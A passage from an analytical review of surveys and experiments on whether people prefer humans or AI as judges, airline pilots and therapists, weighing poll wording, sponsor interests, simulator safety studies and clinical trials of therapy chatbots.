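Afterwards, players rated how fair their penalty was. Locci and Massoni found similar ratings whether a human or a computer had set the penalty. But players thought a mild penalty was fairer if a human had chosen it instead of a severe one than if the computer had drawn it by chance. They seem to have given the human credit for mercy. The observers were reluctant to hand their decisions to the algorithm, except when they had no discretion over the penalty.

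A similar split appeared in a decision that didn't involve wrongdoing. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which either a human or an algorithm decided how to redistribute money among participants. Over 60% preferred the algorithm, and fear of human bias didn't explain their choice. Yet they viewed the decisions more favourably when humans had made them. People may therefore choose an algorithm and be less satisfied with its decision than they would have been with a human's.

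But having a stake in the case doesn't always make people prefer an algorithm. In an experiment reported in *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (Yalcin and colleagues, 2022), 608 Americans imagined that they and their spouse had agreed to divorce and would take the case to court. They trusted a human judge more than an algorithm and were more willing to file the case with a human. They viewed the algorithm particularly unfavourably when the divorce was emotionally difficult. These participants had only an imagined stake in the case. They may also have reacted differently from the rule-breakers in the game because a divorcing couple has broken no rule and has less reason to fear an angry judge.

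The offence may matter as well. In *Perceptions of Justice*, Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi (2024) described to 209 people a penalty imposed by either a judge or an AI program. For leaving dog waste on the pavement, the offender got two hours of community service, which people rated equally fair whether it came from the judge or the AI. They expected the AI's penalty to deter more, rating it 5.1 on a seven-point scale against 3.8 for the judge's. For starting a fire that burned ten hectares of forest, the offender got a year in prison. People rated this sentence slightly fairer from the judge, at 4.8 against 4.5, but with 65 and 51 people in the two groups, the difference could easily be chance.

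None of these experiments involved a defendant awaiting a real sentence. The nearest evidence is The Harris Poll's *Americans' Verdict*, a press release on a 2023 survey, which reports that most respondents who said the justice system had mistreated them were open to an AI judge. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as mistreatment, and they may have wanted a different judge rather than an AI one.

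### Distrust of courts, and the wording of questions

The survey behind that release, the Harris Poll's *Judicial System Sentiment* (2023), produced the most striking figures in favour of AI judges. Of the 2,002 US adults surveyed, 43% agreed that they would prefer an AI judge to a human one in a potential court hearing, 45% would trust an AI judge to sentence them more fairly, and 59% thought AI judges would be more equitable in sentencing. Among Black Americans, 61% would prefer an AI judge, as would 62% of millennials.

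One explanation is distrust of the courts. In the same survey, 79% agreed that courts don't provide equal justice to all. About six in ten people, and eight in ten Black Americans, said a court had treated them or someone they knew unfairly. People who expect a human judge to be biased against them have more to gain from a replacement. Distrust of the police would also help explain why human police officers did no better than an algorithm in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study. They point to police violence such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020, though they didn't measure trust in the police.

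Distrust can't be the whole explanation, because far more people complained about the courts than preferred an AI judge. Fine and colleagues also found that Black participants rated judges as more legitimate than White participants did, which isn't what one would expect if distrust of human judges were driving Black Americans toward AI.

The wording probably raised Harris's figures. People tend to agree with statements that a pollster puts to them, and The Harris Poll asked whether they agreed with a series of claims that criticised the courts or praised AI judges. Large majorities agreed with nearly every criticism, including 75% who agreed that courts seem to be taking freedom away. Yet other surveys find more confidence in the courts. According to Court News Ohio's *State Courts Top List of Trusted Government Institutions, Poll Finds*, 61% of registered voters in 2023 and 62% in 2025 had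 a great deal of confidence or some confidence in their state's courts.

Hopes for what AI would do for the courts vary just as much. Harris found that 62% agreed AI judges would help prevent long waits for hearings. 2Civility's *NCSC Survey Finds Public Trust in State Courts Remains Strong* reports that only 31% of voters in the National Center for State Courts' 2025 annual survey thought AI would help state courts work faster and more efficiently. The different questions are a more likely reason for the lower figure than growing familiarity with weak programs, because AI improved greatly between the two surveys.

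The Harris question also didn't say how accurate the machine is, whether it holds a hearing, or whether anyone can overrule it, details that most experiments specify. Respondents could therefore compare an ideal AI judge with the courts they know. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, both the human and the algorithm were highly competent, so participants had much less reason to want to avoid the human. The results can both be true, because someone who prefers a good human judge to a good machine may still prefer the machine to the judge they expect to get.

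More recent polls lean toward humans. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports that more than 73% of 2,122 US adults surveyed by Johns Hopkins University wanted a legal right to interact with a real person in settings that included court. That person could be a clerk rather than a judge.

A 2026 survey asked Californians about fairness more directly. KOTA Radio's *Survey Finds 73 Percent of Californians Unaware Courts Use AI*, a press release, reports that 46% thought rulings made with AI assistance would be less fair than those made entirely by a judge and human staff, 17% thought they would be equally fair, 13% thought they would be fairer, and 24% were unsure. A press release is weaker evidence than a full survey report, but the question is close to the one courts now face because it concerns AI assistance rather than replacement. The survey also found that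 73% didn't know courts were already using AI to help draft rulings, so many of those who would object didn't know there was anything to object to.

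## Do passengers want a pilot on board?

Most people say they would not board an airliner without a pilot today, but many would consider it if pilotless planes had a better safety record than human-flown ones. A machine's performance seems to matter more to people in flying than in sentencing, where doubts about its accuracy explain only part of their resistance. But polls are a poor guide to the details because they often combine three proposals that would change the cockpit in very different ways.

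### From two pilots to none

The mildest proposal keeps two pilots on the plane but lets one sleep while the other flies alone for two hours or more during the cruise. Regulators call this extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs). Pilots in Europe can already take turns napping at their stations for up to 45 minutes. Longer breaks could let airlines send fewer pilots on long-haul flights, which often carry extra crew so that everyone can rest.

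In single-pilot operations (SiPOs), one person would fly the plane from take-off to landing, perhaps with help from someone on the ground. The most radical proposal leaves nobody in the cockpit, and either a computer or a remote pilot flies the plane. A plane with a remote pilot is still under human control.

Pilots already leave much of the flying to machines. Nusca (2017), in *1 in 2 People Say They Won’t Fly In a Fully Automated*, quotes John Cox, a retired airline captain, who said many modern jets could fly the approach, touch down, follow the runway's centreline and brake automatically, but couldn't reverse thrust or turn off the runway by themselves. Airbus has since tested a plane that taxis, takes off and lands automatically, with pilots supervising.

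Some aircraft can land themselves if the pilot collapses and a passenger presses a button, according to Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*. They describe the pilot of a newer airliner, such as an Airbus A350 or a Boeing 787, as someone who manages systems and makes decisions. A passenger who wants a pilot on board therefore largely wants someone to handle the unexpected.

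### Would people board a plane without a pilot?

Researchers at Kingston University London surveyed 312 passengers for *Feasibility and Challenges of Pilotless Passenger Aircraft* (2025). Only 23% said they would definitely or probably board a pilotless plane, and 61% said they were unlikely or very unlikely to. When asked whether they would consider it if pilotless planes had a better safety record than human-operated ones, 47% said they were likely to and 31% highly likely.

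The jump from 23% to 78% is the best evidence that passengers mainly doubt the machine's performance, because the same people answered both questions. It probably overstates the effect, since people who would consider a flight might not board it. The sample was also unusual, since 93% of respondents were aged 18 to 34 and two-thirds were men. The researchers recruited them online, partly through social media. Older passengers might well be harder to persuade.

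Earlier surveys gave very different answers. In a 2017 survey of 8,000 people by the investment bank UBS, 54% were unlikely to take a pilotless flight and 17% would try one, according to Fox Business' *Airlines and passengers to benefit from pilotless planes, says new study*. Americans were the most willing, at 27%. UBS expected opinion to change and thought a majority might be willing by the middle of the century.

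Two years later, the engineering software company Ansys reported much more enthusiasm among 22,041 adults in 11 markets, including the United States, China and India. *Public not so scared of autonomous aircraft* (Creedy, 2019) reports that 70% would be willing to fly in an autonomous aircraft in their lifetime, and 58% within the next decade. In a Saint Louis University survey of 1,506 people, 44% thought they would probably agree to fly on a future airliner with no pilot in the cockpit (AVweb, *Research*).

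The surveys showing the most opposition to pilotless planes come from unions. ALPA's *Global Transport Workers Unite Against Single-Pilot Operations* (2024), a press release from the largest pilots' union, reports a worldwide survey by the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) in which 76% of respondents said they would not feel comfortable on a plane without a pilot on board. The release omits the sample size and the exact question.

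Unions have also polled the public about flights with only one pilot. The Australian and International Pilots Association (AIPA) commissioned a poll of 1,022 Australian adults and published it in November 2023. According to AIPA's *Passengers reject single-pilot flights*, 89% would feel less safe with one pilot at the controls instead of two or more, and 83% would be more hesitant to book.

| Survey | Who ran or paid for it | What it asked about | Answer |
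|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, 2017 | Investment bank | A flight without pilots | 17% willing, 54% unwilling |
| Ansys, 2019 | Engineering software company | An autonomous flight within ten years | 58% willing |
| Ansys, 2019 | Engineering software company | An autonomous flight within their lifetime | 70% willing |
| Saint Louis University | University | A future airliner without a pilot | 44% more likely than not to fly |
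| AIPA, 2023 | Pilots' union | One pilot instead of two or more | 89% would feel less safe |
| ITF, 2024 | Federation of transport unions | A plane with no pilot on board | 76% uncomfortable |
| Kingston, 2025 | University | A flight without a pilot | 23% willing, 61% unwilling |
| Kingston, 2025 | University | The same, with a better safety record than human-flown planes | 78% likely to consider it |

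The poll results match the interests of the sponsors. Ansys, which sells software that engineers use to design autonomous vehicles, found the public ready for them. Unions whose members would lose work found the public firmly opposed. The sponsors didn't need to falsify anything to get these results, because they asked different questions. Ansys invited people to imagine decades of progress, while the unions asked how safe or comfortable they would feel. In AIPA's poll, only 21% of respondents knew of the push to cut the number of pilots, so most were reacting to an idea that was new to them, and the question offered them fewer pilots than they were used to.

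Ansys found that willingness to fly on an autonomous plane was 12 percentage points higher when it asked about respondents' lifetimes instead of the next decade. More than 80% of its respondents aged 18 to 24 were willing, compared with 45% of those aged 65 or older. Yet Kingston's respondents, nearly all of them under 35, were mostly unwilling when the researchers asked about a pilotless plane without mentioning a safety record.

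The surveys' questions differ too much to show whether passengers have become more willing to fly without a pilot since 2017. But YouGov's June 2026 poll suggests that refusal is still not rare, despite AI's rapid progress over those nine years.

### What familiarity and low fares do

Fewer than 10% of Ansys's respondents knew how much of a flight the autopilot already handles, and knowing this might reassure people. After learning that a pilot had controlled only the first and last ten minutes of their most recent flight, 36% said they would feel safer on an autonomous plane. Most respondents did not say this, even though a company that wants to promote automation has good reason to choose a reassuring fact.

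People who know more about aviation aren't always more willing to fly on pilotless planes. The Saint Louis survey included 355 readers of AVweb, an aviation news site, and only 36% thought they were more likely than not to fly on one, compared with about 46% of everyone else. Some of these readers are presumably pilots, and may have been thinking of their jobs as well as the risks.

The Kingston researchers found the same mix of respect for automation and resistance to it among 15 professional pilots. Fourteen agreed that automation had made flying safer, but twelve opposed removing pilots from the cockpit. Only one believed that a pilotless plane could make decisions as well as a human in an emergency. Fifteen volunteers can't represent the profession, but most pilots probably feel the same way.

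Lower fares seem to persuade few people who are afraid of pilotless planes. UBS estimated that these planes could save airlines $35 billion a year, including $31 billion from employing fewer pilots, and that American fares could fall by about a tenth. Half of its respondents said they wouldn't buy a ticket for a pilotless flight even if it was cheaper. People who think a plane might crash would probably not board it to save a tenth of the fare. In the Kingston survey, 223 of the 312 passengers said a proven safety record would influence their acceptance, and 156 said cost would. Price may matter more once people believe the plane is safe.

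### The people who already fly without a pilot

Pilotless passenger flights in China offer better evidence than any poll about whether people will board an aircraft with no pilot. EHang's EH216-S is a small electric aircraft with 16 rotors that takes off vertically and flies itself. By September 2026, it had completed more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in the city of Hefei, according to *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026). *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (Xinhua, 2026) reports nearly 100,000 flights of the aircraft across 23 countries, but that total doesn't show how many carried passengers.

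The service is not yet an ordinary taxi. Chinese regulators gave EHang's operating companies certificates for pilotless passenger flights in 2025, and Daleo, in *China approves passenger operations with self flying electric aircraft*, prematurely reported that customers could buy tickets. The Hefei site was still on trial when a reporter visited in mid-July 2026, according to 吴 (2026) in *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, an August report for China's National Business Daily. Members of the public could book a ride through an app, but the operator did not have permission to sell them tickets.

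EHang says that passengers at its two trial sites, in Hefei and Guangzhou, rated its pilotless flights 4.94 out of 5. These passengers had chosen to try the flights, so the score shows only that enthusiasts enjoyed them. The flights were also short pleasure trips, and someone willing to take one might still refuse to cross an ocean without a pilot.

A small service needs only a small number of willing passengers. If 17% of Hefei's residents were willing to fly without a pilot, the share UBS found in 2017, they could fill those 5,000 flights many times over. An airline, however, has to fill large planes every day and would struggle if half its customers went to a competitor with pilots. Reluctant passengers could therefore keep pilots on airliners for years without stopping air taxis from spreading.

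Regulation has held EHang back so far. 吴 reports that EHang's founder, Hu Huazhi, told investors that approval for commercial flights in Hefei slipped after a serious accident in late June involving a light aircraft with a human pilot. Hu insisted that the delay was not due to weak demand or any fault in EHang's technology. He has an obvious interest in that explanation, but Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* also attributes the delay to an "indefinite regulatory stall at home". Until tickets go on sale, nobody will know how many people would pay to fly this way, or would choose it over a piloted aircraft on the same route.

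### Is one pilot as safe as two?

Aircraft manufacturers wanted to make a more modest change by letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as keeping two at the controls. A team led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre completed it in June 2025.

In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) compared a normal crew with a pilot whose colleague is asleep, considering possible events from a fuel leak to a hijacking. They drew on earlier research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two sets of flight simulator experiments. One set, in an Airbus A320 simulator, studied sleep, fatigue and boredom. The other, in an A350 simulator, studied how a lone pilot copes with routine flying and emergencies.

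The pilot at the controls might faint, have a stroke or become confused. When there are two pilots, each can notice this in the other. In an older simulation of subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to realise that something was wrong. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect incapacitation as well as a co-pilot, who can see that someone is sweating or making illogical inputs and ask about it. Sensors attached to the body might help, but pilots would probably reject them as intrusive.

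A pilot alone for hours may also fall asleep. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo stretch, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. Waking the other pilot only partly helps, because someone who has just woken can be groggy for up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot may have as little as 15 seconds to wake up, understand the danger and put on an oxygen mask.

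A second pilot also catches mistakes. During a simulated medical emergency in the cabin, one pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to and corrected the error only after the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. A computer could check some predictable actions, but Rutten and colleagues doubted current technology could check every decision. They also raised the problem of toilet breaks, which healthy pilots need a little less often than every two hours, while the planned solo stretches lasted up to two and a half hours.

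Some results were more favourable. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting. But the experiment was small, and the pilot who had been resting was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began.

EASA concluded that, with current cockpit designs, equal safety with one pilot "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This is weaker than finding that flying with one pilot is dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they were developing to support a lone pilot, so nobody could judge how much they would help. AINonline's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that the agency had already said the cockpit would need to change first. EASA now wants to test new technology on flights with two pilots and has left open the possibility of smaller crews later.

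The case for a second pilot is stronger when the alternative is one pilot for the whole flight. In the companion report on single-pilot operations, Rutten and colleagues cite American accident data from 1980 to 1989. On charter and other on-demand flights, 32 cases of pilot incapacitation led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. On scheduled airline flights, the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely in all 51 cases. The contrast is hard to dismiss, although automation has improved greatly since then and charter planes differ from airliners in many other ways.

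If a lone pilot collapses during take-off or landing, the plane has to take over almost at once. The companion report therefore concludes that a single-pilot airliner must be able to fly itself, while the pilot mostly watches and makes decisions when something unforeseen happens. Once a plane is safe enough to fly with one pilot, much of the safety argument for keeping that pilot may be gone, which makes one pilot an awkward stopping point between two and none.

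It could also shift authority away from the cockpit. In one design, an operator on the ground supervises several flights and gives full attention to any pilot who needs help. Passengers would still have a pilot on board, but the operator would do part of the pilot's job.

### Do passengers want anything besides safety?

EASA's study measured risk, not passengers' preferences. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists the groups consulted as regulators, pilots, airlines, air traffic controllers, air navigation providers and manufacturers, with no passenger organisation. But the study's findings make passengers' caution look reasonable. Someone who feels less safe with one pilot agrees with the available evidence, and may not place any special value on human flying.

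Respondents to the Kingston survey also worried mainly about safety. Their main concerns about pilotless flight were technical reliability (73%), cybersecurity (62%) and decisions in an emergency (55%). If these were the only objections, a good enough safety record would eventually overcome them all.

A minority might still refuse. 15% of the Kingston passengers said they were unlikely to consider a pilotless flight even if pilotless planes had a better safety record than human-flown ones, and another 4% said they were highly unlikely to. This suggests that at most about a fifth of them objected on principle. The share may be smaller, because some may distrust safety statistics or dislike flying in any plane. It could be larger in an older and more typical group of passengers.

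In the same survey, 26% of respondents said their main concern about technology's encroachment on society was humans losing control to robots and AI, while 24% said lost jobs and 18% said less social contact. A good safety record would not remove these concerns. But most of these people would still consider the flight, so their general unease about automation may not affect which ticket they buy.

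One of the pilots came closer to objecting on principle, writing that "total removal of the pilot removes the conscience of the flight". As a group, though, the pilots named practical conditions for accepting pilotless planes. Proven backup systems were essential to 80% of them, approval by regulators worldwide to 67%, and open safety data from trials to 60%. About 70% also saw pilotless planes as a long-term threat to their jobs, which gives them a reason to resist that passengers don't have.

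A 2024 opinion piece in Fortune, written for the American pilots' union, cites a poll the union commissioned in which nearly 80% of US adults said remotely operated planes would make them feel less safe. A human would still fly such a plane, so human control alone evidently doesn't satisfy these people. Two possible reasons, both about safety, are that they fear the radio link will fail and that they want a pilot who would die in a crash too and so has every reason to prevent one.

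Some passengers are probably also comforted by hearing a calm captain during turbulence. An airline could still provide this by putting a trained person on board to talk to them, while a computer or staff in a distant control room made every decision about the flight.

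## Do people want a human therapist?

Most people say they would rather have a human therapist, but many also discuss their mental health with AI. Therapy is a good case for comparing what people say with what they do, because anyone with a phone can describe a problem to a chatbot, whereas few people have had the chance to board a pilotless plane.

### Preferring humans and using AI

*Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 in October 2025 and found that 35% used AI tools at least one day in a typical week to discuss or deal with mental health concerns. Two-thirds of these users did so only one or two days a week. The survey invitation mentioned mental health but not AI, so it shouldn't have attracted AI enthusiasts in particular. Still, respondents came from an online panel and may use AI more than most people their age.

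Respondents also rated seeking help from a professional and seeking help from AI on a seven-point scale, using pairs of words such as "useless" and "useful". Professionals scored 1.7 points higher for a general mental health concern and 2.0 points higher for suicidal thoughts. Even people who used AI for their mental health rated professionals higher on average.

Heavy users were a partial exception. They made up 5.5% of the sample and used AI for their mental health daily or for long stretches several days a week. For a general concern, they rated AI 5.6 and professionals 5.3, but only 56 of them answered that version of the question, so the difference could easily be chance. They rated professionals about as highly as other people did, and AI much more highly than other people did. For suicidal thoughts, heavy users also rated professionals above AI.

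Some people may be replacing their therapist with AI. Among the 511 AI users who had ever seen a mental health professional, 28% said they had gone less often since starting to use AI, 14% had gone more often and 57% had noticed no change. Half of the heavy users had gone less often. But people whose therapy had already ended for other reasons might also report going less often. Among AI users still seeing a professional, 16% had gone less often and 26% more often, so AI seems to supplement therapy for many of them.

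Estimates of how many people use AI this way vary widely because surveys measure different things. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 6% of adults said they had used AI "for therapy", while 25% had used it for advice on a personal matter. George Mason University's *New survey explores the promise and peril of using AI* reports that 54% of 507 adults used AI to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs in December 2025. That survey was conducted as an online chat, which may have suited people who like chatbots. Many people who tell a chatbot about their anxiety evidently don't call this therapy, and they can still insist that a therapist should be human.

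### What people say about AI therapists

Most Americans are uncomfortable with the idea of an AI therapist. YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems* reports that 66% of adults in the April poll would be uncomfortable with one if they were seeking therapy, and 23% would be comfortable. But the question compared an AI therapist on a smartphone app with an in-person visit, so some of the 66% might also have objected to a video call with a human. The question also didn't mention price or a waiting list, so respondents could assume the in-person visit was easy to get.

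Adults under 30 were about twice as likely as older adults to be comfortable with an AI therapist (37% against 20%). The younger group's figure had risen from 23% in August 2025. But the share of under-30s who were very concerned that AI would make mental health problems worse also rose, from 29% in June 2025 to 45% in spring 2026.

YouGov's *Can an AI chatbot be your therapist?*, from 2024, found that 55% of adults under 30 were comfortable discussing mental health with a "confidential" chatbot. That is well above the 37% in the 2026 poll, even though chatbots improved a great deal between the two. The most likely reason is the wording, since the 2024 question described the chatbot as confidential, while the 2026 question reminded people of the human they would be giving up.

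More Americans think chatbots hurt people with mental health problems than think they help, according to a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). Of the 3,488 adults surveyed, 36% said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for depression, and 17% said they do more to help (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*). For loneliness, the figures were 39% and 19%. Many others weren't sure.

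People judge AI therapy more harshly than they judge those who use it. Verasight's *A third of Americans view AI-as-therapist users negatively* (2026) surveyed 1,000 adults in May and found that 35% had a negative view of people who use AI as a therapist or mentor, 10% had a positive view, and 55% had neither. A negative view could reflect contempt or concern that these people are getting poor help.

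Therapists are more sceptical of AI therapy than the public is. Békés and Aafjes-van Doorn asked 658 clinicians, 451 patients and 520 members of the general community about therapy from chatbots and from animated AI characters in *Who Wants to Have an AI Therapist?* The community group was the most optimistic, and clinicians particularly doubted whether the tools would be usable. Clinicians know more about therapy than the public does, but they also have jobs to protect. Still, the survey found that a person's general attitude to AI was more closely linked to acceptance than their profession or demographic group was. Jungherr and colleagues found something similar for military AI.

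### People prefer humans even when AI writes better replies

People could prefer human therapists because they expect better answers from them. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, tested this with questions that people had posted on a website where licensed therapists reply. For each of 90 questions, the researchers paired a therapist's answer with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. They asked 150 ordinary users and 23 licensed therapists to rate the answers, without mentioning that AI had written some of them.

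Users rated the AI answers higher on every measure. They found these answers clearer, more supportive, more respectful and better at answering the question, and liked them more overall. The therapists generally agreed, and also rated the AI answers as more professionally acceptable, but there were only 23 therapists, so many of their results are less certain.

Yet about three-quarters of the users said they would rather get help from a human therapist, and none strongly preferred AI. Most of the therapists also preferred human help for their patients. Only about a quarter would recommend AI even for general information, and 70% were extremely unlikely to recommend it for the kind of advice given in therapy sessions.

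These answers can be consistent. A single reply on a public message board isn't therapy, and the therapists who posted there may have written quickly. The AI answers were also much longer, which may have made them look more thorough. A client might reasonably think a chatbot writes a good paragraph but a therapist will notice more over six months. More than 40% of the users also said they were likely to use AI for their own mental health questions, but they could still want a human if they had to choose.

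In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) had participants choose whether a human or an AI would respond to them. In three of the four studies, participants imagined situations, such as finding that their father had died in his sleep. After each choice, they read and rated a reply that really came from the source they had picked. In the fourth study, people described six situations from their own lives and later received replies to up to two of them. The AI replies came from GPT-4o or, in the third study, from an earlier set of AI responses.

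| Participants | Situations | Who wrote the human replies | Choices for a human | AI's lead in empathy ratings, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 adults | Imagined | Undergraduate research assistants | 57% | 0.89 |
| 196 students | Imagined | Undergraduate research assistants | 58% | 0.83 |
| 195 students | Imagined | Crisis responders and hand-picked members of the public | 62% | 0.18 |
| 148 adults | Their own | Members of the public | 58% | 0.26 |

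(The 0.89 in the first row is an average of six ratings, including how comforted and cared for people felt.)

In every study, people chose a human more often than AI, but rated the AI replies as more empathetic. In the first three, they made 16 or 20 choices, so they could see that the AI's replies were better and switch to it, but they still chose humans more often. The preference is modest, though. People chose AI about four times in ten, and in the first and last studies a quarter of them chose it most of the time.

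The human replies came from strangers who would never hear from the participants again. Clients often see a therapist for months, and the therapist remembers what they said. The study therefore probably underestimates how strongly people prefer a therapist they know, although a chatbot that someone has used for months might also gain from familiarity.

### The same words under a different label

People may prefer a human's reply because of its words or because they believe a person wrote it. Researchers can separate the two reasons by keeping the text the same and changing only the stated author, as in the experiments on judges.

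*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described an emotional experience of their own and received a reply written by AI. According to the preprint, those who believed a human had written the reply rated it as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. Participants rated the reply lower when they suspected that the supposed human had used AI to help write it.

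The researchers also varied the kind of empathy the reply expressed. *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, an article from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, where one of the researchers works, explains the result. When the reply showed that the writer understood the person's feelings, the label made almost no difference. When it expressed shared feeling or concern, people rated it higher if they thought a human had written it. They seem willing to believe that AI can work out that they are sad, but not that it feels sad for them or cares what happens next.

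When the researchers offered participants an immediate reply from an AI or a slower one from a human, many chose to wait for the human. Some even chose to wait for a human who would read their story without replying. These participants must have valued being heard by a person, since such a reader can't offer advice or comforting words. Those who chose AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious.

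In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) found that the label matters much less. They used 50 pieces of relationship advice written by people and 50 written by GPT-4, all addressed to a friend facing a break-up. In their first experiment, they told the 641 participants that the advice came from a human, that it came from AI, or nothing about its source. The AI advice scored 4.0 out of 5 for overall quality and the human advice 3.6, whatever the label. Labelling a text "AI" instead of "human" lowered its average score on every measure, but by at most about 0.2 points, and the researchers couldn't rule out chance.

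The two studies probably differ because Festor and colleagues' participants judged advice meant for somebody else. An onlooker can judge whether a message is kind and sensible without needing anyone to care about them. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) also studied onlookers, who preferred AI replies even when they knew which replies came from AI, and even when the human replies came from trained crisis responders. But being an onlooker can't be the whole explanation, because PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy until people learn a machine* describes a study in which readers rated human therapy transcripts much higher once they knew who had written them. Readers may expect more from a therapist than from a friend giving advice.

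Clients may object even when a human therapist only uses AI behind the scenes. Psychiatric News' *For Psychotherapy Patients, No AI Is Better Than Any AI* reports a survey of 201 adults, who significantly preferred therapists to communicate without AI assistance, whether face to face or by text. Fine and colleagues found a similar reaction to judges who used AI. A therapist who sends AI-drafted messages still has the final say, but clients who find out may feel they have lost some of what they came for.

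### Does AI therapy work?

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College designed to follow established methods of psychotherapy. It enrolled 210 adults with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that users' symptoms fell an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and that concerns related to eating disorders fell 19%. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) adds that users spent about six hours with the chatbot and felt a bond with it similar to what patients report with human therapists.

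Nicholas Jacobson, who led the trial, compared its results to those of the best outpatient therapy. But the trial had no group that saw a therapist. Participants who didn't use Therabot were put on a waiting list, according to Nearby's *AI Therapist Reduced Depression Symptoms by 51%* (2026), so the trial can show that Therabot is better than waiting, but not that it is as good as a human therapist.

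Evidence on other chatbots is less impressive, partly because much of it is old. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combined ten trials with 1,301 participants. All the chatbots used cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The comparison groups mostly got a book, a place on a waiting list or conventional care. The chatbots reduced depression moderately, by 0.4 standard deviations more than these alternatives, but had no detectable effect on anxiety. Eight of the ten chatbots selected their replies from prepared material, so the results are weak evidence about current AI.

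It is also unclear how long the benefits last. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (April 2026) cites a 2024 review that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety three months later. The paper also reports that only 16% of mental health chatbots built on large language models had gone through rigorous clinical testing.

A newer trial, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026), did compare AI with humans, but only in giving written feedback. Swedish adults with social anxiety took a nine-week online course and received weekly feedback from either a human or AI. The researchers told some participants the truth about the source and deceived the rest, having warned everyone beforehand that they might be misled. This let them separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of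 believing that it came from a human.

Before the course began, 74% of those screened thought treatment with human feedback sounded more credible, and 14% thought treatment with AI feedback did. Afterwards, the researchers found no sign that the real or believed source of the feedback had affected people's anxiety or their bond with whoever wrote it. On a 68-point scale of social anxiety, those who got AI feedback ended up 1.2 points worse than those who got human feedback, and those told it came from AI ended up 0.7 points better than those told it came from a human. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

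This doesn't prove that AI feedback is as good. The researchers planned to recruit 480 people but stopped at 263, and only 96 of the 176 who received feedback completed the final anxiety questionnaire. The results are compatible with AI being worse by nearly six points, more than the 3.3 the researchers had set as the largest acceptable difference. The deception also only partly worked, since people who were told that a human wrote their feedback were on average unsure whether one had. People who got no feedback improved about as much as those who did, so it may not have mattered much who wrote it.

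Many participants didn't seem to care much who wrote the feedback. About half said at the start that they would prefer a human, but 37% had no preference. At the end, the researchers offered to reveal who had really written the feedback, and only about a fifth wanted to know.

A licensed psychologist reviewed every AI message before it went out and never changed one, perhaps because the psychologist found nothing wrong. If reviewers typically make so few changes, a clinic could keep a professional in charge of messages to far more clients than the professional could write to. Hlynsson and colleagues put the usual time for writing feedback at about 20 minutes per patient each week.

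### What is the preference for?

People prefer human therapists partly because they think AI is less effective. In YouGov's spring 2026 polling, 55% said AI is worse than professionals at conducting therapy, 10% said it is better, and 50% expected it to be worse in ten years. But 66% were uncomfortable with an AI therapist, so at least a tenth of Americans seem to be uncomfortable without saying that AI is worse. Some of them may be unsure how good AI is, and others may want a human however good it is.

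People seem to value being cared about separately from getting good advice. Rubin and colleagues' participants rated AI lower than humans for claiming to share their feelings, even though the words were the same. One theory is that a human's sympathy means more because it takes effort. Wenger and colleagues found some support for this, since people rated replies higher when they thought more effort had gone into them. But they also thought the AI had made more effort than the humans. They may have judged effort by how long or careful the reply was, without considering how much effort the AI needed to write it.

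Confidentiality could count for or against a human therapist. In an undated YouGov poll on AI health tools, 49% named data privacy as a concern about using them for mental health, nearly as many as named harmful advice (50%) or a lack of human nuance (53%). George Mason's respondents also worried about data security, but listed anonymity as a benefit of AI. Someone ashamed of a problem may be more willing to trust a company with it than to tell a person face to face.

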